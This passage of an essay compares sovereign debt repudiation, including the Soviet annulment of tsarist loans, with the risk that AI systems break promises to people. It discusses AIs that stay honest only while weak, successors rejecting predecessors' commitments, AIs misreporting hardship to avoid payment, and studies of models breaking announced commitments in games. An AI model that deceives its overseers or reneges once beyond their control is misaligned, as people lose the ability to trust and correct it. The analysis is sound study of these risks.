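Costa Rica avoided one debt on similar grounds. In 1920 it repudiated the debts of Federico Tinoco, a dictator who had fled the country. Britain sent a gunboat on behalf of the creditors, and Costa Rica agreed to arbitration. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Taft, ruled in 1923 that Tinoco's government could bind the country even though he had seized power illegally. But he decided that Costa Rica owed nothing on a loan from the Royal Bank of Canada, because the bank must have known that Tinoco would live on the money in exile.

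### The Soviet repudiation of 1918

In February 1918 Russia's revolutionary government annulled the tsar's debts, including "all foreign loans, without exception". Lenders had some warning. According to International Viewpoint's *The Russian Revolution Debt Repudiation War and Peace*, the government was carrying out a decision the St Petersburg workers' council had made in 1905.

The British government had lent Russia £500–600 million, mostly for the war, and British owners also lost about £200 million in confiscated property. In France, 1.6 million investors registered claims worth more than 11 billion francs. Russian securities had made up about 4.5% of French private wealth.

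The Soviets argued that the Russian people had neither agreed to the tsar's loans nor benefited from them. They also released Persia, Turkey and China, among others, from debts to the old empire, which suggests they took the principle seriously. But they demanded the gold the tsar's government had sent abroad, claiming its assets while rejecting its debts, and showed little interest in working out which loans had been odious in this sense. Denza and Poulsen conclude that the Soviets used the idea mainly as a bargaining lever.

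In 1921 the Soviets offered to recognise some pre-war debts in return for loans and diplomatic recognition. At a conference in Genoa the next year, they put the Allies' claims against them at 65 billion gold francs and demanded 125 billion for the damage Allied troops had done in Russia's civil war. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, suggested cancelling part of the war debt and letting Russia wait ten years before it started repaying the rest, but the Soviets refused. In 1924 the Foreign Office's legal adviser privately warned that Britain would struggle to justify having stayed in the civil war after Germany's defeat.

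Oosterlinck followed a Russian bond that traded in Paris. It sold for 55% of its face value the day after the repudiation and never fell below 45% before the end of 1919. Holders hoped that the Soviets would lose the civil war, that Poland and other new states would take on a share of the debt, or that the French government would compensate them, as it had for about half of investors' losses when Mexico repudiated its debts in 1864. So the price mostly reflected hopes that somebody other than the Soviets would pay.

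The repudiation made it much harder for the Soviet Union to borrow. Denza and Poulsen find that it remained largely shut out of international capital markets for many years. But governments that wanted to sell it goods were more willing to offer credit. International Viewpoint's *Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success* points out that the United States set up a bank in 1934 to finance trade with the Soviet Union, and France then offered loans for buying French products. The American bank never made its planned loans, however, because talks over the old debts failed.

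The legal scholar Odette Lienau, whose work Gill reviews, thinks the Soviets would have found lenders more willing if they had said they were too poor to pay and asked for the default to be excused. Instead, they rejected the rule that a new government owes its predecessor's debts, and other borrowers might have copied them.

Some creditors eventually recovered a little from Russian assets in their own countries. An American programme completed in 1959 recognised losses of about $70.5 million before interest but had only about $8.7 million to distribute, or about 12 cents on the dollar, according to the Department of Justice's *Claims Against the Soviet Union* (2014). British claimants waited until 1986 and got about 2% of what they were owed, from tsarist money frozen in British banks. In return, the Soviet Union dropped its claim for war damage. Russia later paid France $400 million, but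 some French bondholders kept suing. In 2005 a Paris appeal court dismissed their claims because of sovereign immunity, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Russia in Dismissal of €350 Million Claims by French Holders* (2005).

Other new governments have repudiated debts, including Cuba's in 1960 and North Korea's in 1976, but Gill thinks this has become less acceptable. After the fall of Saddam Hussein, many people at home and abroad urged Iraq to reject his debts as illegitimate, but it negotiated large reductions instead.

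### When one AI replaces another

A state usually keeps its land, people and tax revenue when its government changes, so creditors still know who owes them money. People's claims against a company or a public fund would also survive the replacement of the AI that ran it, at least while courts could enforce them. But if an AI made a promise in its own name, its successor might take over its data centres and reject the promise, much as the Soviets claimed the tsar's gold but refused to pay his debts.

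The successor could even argue that the promise was odious, because people had obtained it by threatening to shut the earlier AI down and the successor had no part in the bargain. Even if the argument were bad, people would have no court in which to challenge it.

New governments also have practical reasons to accept old debts, because they usually want recognition, trade or loans from other countries. Even the Soviets were willing to discuss payment for this reason. An AI that could do without people wouldn't need to bargain with them.

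The risk of repudiation would also add up if developers replaced their models often. Suppose a new AI takes over every six months, and each has a 90% chance of honouring the promises it inherits. The chance that a promise survives five years, or ten replacements, would be about 35%.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that an AI agent could keep from those it has no means of keeping. For example, an agent with no lasting memory can't keep a promise to remember something. A promise to pay a pension in 2050 would be just as empty if the developer was about to retire the model that made it, unless something bound later models to keep it.

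### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to break its word

The same problem arises if an AI stays in place but becomes much more capable. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that people could still shut down. People offer to let it become superintelligent if it promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse, because the AI would not keep its promise.

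Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value promises for their own sake. Humans kept their word because they would meet the same people again, but natural selection could not easily produce a mind that was honest only when its reputation was at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. They think AI training is unlikely to produce the same dislike. Even humans often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side, as happened with the treaties made with Native American nations.

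A superintelligent AI would have no practical reason to keep its promise either, because nobody could punish it and people would have nothing more to offer it. In the repayment condition, its L would be zero.

Some AIs might be able to bind themselves anyway. Suppose a reckless company is two months from building an AI that would destroy both humanity and an existing AI. The existing AI would have a strong reason to offer people a sincere deal. But a dishonest AI would offer the same deal in the same words, so people couldn't tell which AI was sincere.

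Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should pay if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But even if 90% of used cars work, a dealer who sees that the buyer knows nothing about cars can bring out a broken one. An AI might likewise keep its promises to anyone who could check them and break its promises to people, who couldn't.

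People couldn't check whether the AI's promise was sincere by asking it for a lie detector, because they couldn't tell whether the detector worked. The AI might also be sincere but wrong about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that adults don't usually feel bound by promises they made at age four.

### How two programs can trust each other

AIs that could read each other's reasoning might be able to avoid this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, but both get shorter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both inform.

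In 2014 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published results on programs that play this game after reading each other's code. One program, FairBot, stays silent (cooperates) if it can prove that its opponent will too. Otherwise, it informs on its opponent (defects).

| FairBot's opponent | Can FairBot prove that it will cooperate? | What FairBot does |
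|---|---|---|
| A program that always cooperates | Yes | Cooperates |
| A program that always defects | No | Defects |
| Another FairBot | Yes | Cooperates |

The last row looks circular, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Roughly, if you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, you can prove the statement itself.

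If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find it, see that the other was going to cooperate, and so cooperate too, making the statement true. This argument proves that the statement is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages.

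The same idea could support a loan. Suppose a lender funds only programs it can prove will repay. A program that would keep the money never gets a loan, so a borrower does better by being the kind of program that repays, and the lender doesn't need to punish defaults.

People can't use this method because they would have to read an AI's mind and work out how it would make decisions after becoming much more intelligent. If they couldn't do both, a superintelligent AI could look back and conclude that they would have released any AI that made the right promises, so it would gain nothing by being trustworthy. The researchers designed another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with a FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

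### Could people check an AI's excuse?

An AI might also admit that it owed people money but say it couldn't afford to pay. Lenders need some way to check such an excuse, and Philip II's bankers had one when his silver fleet was late. But if AIs ran the power stations, kept the accounts and operated the satellites, people would have to rely on the AIs' own reports of how bad a year had been.

An AI that only slightly exaggerated how often it had bad years would be very hard to catch. Suppose an honest AI would report a bad year one year in five, but a dishonest one reports one in four. With yearly reports, people would need about 400 years to have an 80% chance of catching the dishonest AI, if they accepted a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one. If it reported a bad year every other year, they would need only about 17 years.

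These excuses would matter mainly while people still had some power over the AI. Once people had none, it could stop paying without explaining why.

### Does it matter if the claim is tiny?

People might own very little compared with a powerful AI and still live well. Suppose an AI economy produced a thousand times as much as the world does today. Paying eight billion people $10,000 a year would take about 0.07% of its output, so stopping the payments might seem hardly worth the AI's trouble.

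Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't have a reason to keep a promise just because keeping it would take few resources. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI could in principle leave people their sunlight and give up almost nothing. But the same share of a $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and someone that rich doesn't give $77 to every stranger who asks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI not to give up resources "even in small quantities" to keep a promise.

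The disagreement becomes clearer if we add a term K to the repayment condition, for whatever value the AI places on keeping its word:

D ≤ βL/(1−β) + K.

The AI needs only a weak reason to pay a small claim. If K is worth even a thousandth of the AI's yearly output, it would cover the 0.07% in the example. But if L and K are both zero, the AI won't pay, however small D is.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AIs might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough for them to leave people a tiny share. I expect this would do more to help people survive than to help them collect debts, because an AI that cared slightly about people might give them what it thought they should have rather than what it owed them.

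A fast-growing AI would also have a reason to delay payment. If its resources doubled every year, the share needed for a given payment would halve every year. Paying would be the greatest burden early on, when the AI was still confined to the Earth and competed with people for land and electricity.

### Training an AI to keep its promises

K might not have to be small. Developers could try to train an AI to care about its commitments, and it might then pay even if nobody could punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, but they expect the habit to fail in a superintelligence. They compare the likely result to ice cream, which people invented to satisfy an evolved taste for foods that helped their ancestors survive. An AI trained to keep deals might similarly end up wanting something that had little to do with paying what it owed.

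This is a reason to doubt that training would work, but it doesn't prove that training would fail. People carry out the wishes of the dead, who can't reward or punish them, so a habit that began as a way of getting future deals can outlast that purpose. But a narrow commitment could still leave people poor, because the AI could keep its word and pay in inflated money, as governments have done.

It would also be hard to know whether the training had worked. In Amador and Phelan's model, lenders become more confident in a government each time it pays, because an opportunistic government might have defaulted. But an opportunistic AI that expected to become much stronger would have good reason to keep its promises until then. If people thought there was a 50% chance that an AI was honest, and a dishonest one would also keep every promise while it was weak, the chance would still be 50% after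 a hundred kept promises.

People could reduce the risk by asking a weak AI to do its part first. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which an AI works safely for a few years and people pay it later. Because courts don't recognise AIs as parties to a contract, the AI's developer would sign contracts with individuals the AI trusted, who would promise to spend the money as it wished. The AI would then have to verify that the contracts were real, since its developer might have faked them. The proposal covers only AIs too weak to take over, and it couldn't secure people an income from a stronger AI afterwards.

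### Do current models keep their promises?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six games with three to five players. They told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked what it would actually do. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish even after announcing that it would order the cheap one.

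On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

These figures probably reflect models ignoring their announcements more than deliberately betraying anyone. Three of the games had two options and three had six. If the announcements covered every option equally, a program that always chose the same option would break half of them in the first three games and five-sixths in the others, or about 67% overall. GPT-5-mini's average was 66.7%. In most cases the models' written reasoning also showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise. The models hadn't chosen the announcements, and they were instructed to maximise their own payout.

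Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let models choose their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same games, and in each round every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The results varied enormously from game to game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
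| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches matched the model's private plan. The models could also become more honest with practice. In the restaurant game, groups of Claude models broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second.

Honesty didn't always make the models more generous. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the restaurant game together, nearly all of them first said they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they kept their word, but only because they now said they would order the expensive dish. They still earned 2 points each, but would have earned 3 if they had all ordered the cheap dish.

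Trust games are closer to lending. One player sends money to another, who can keep it or send some back. In a single round, a purely selfish receiver would return nothing. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that even in a selfish mode, models showed some trust and reciprocity that strategy alone couldn't explain. But over repeated rounds, the way they repaid trust differed significantly from the way people do.

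Current models keep some promises and break others, and a different game or instruction can change their behaviour completely. Shi and his co-authors warn against using the rates they report to estimate how often deployed systems deceive people.

It is even harder to draw conclusions about much stronger AIs. The models were playing for points, and a real payment might affect their choices more or less than points did. They may also have kept some announcements only because they failed to find a way to gain by breaking them. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest in the first study, but it also missed many opportunities to improve its score without harming anyone. Above all, none of the models had power over the people testing them, so even a perfect record would not have shown how they would treat creditors who could no longer switch them off.
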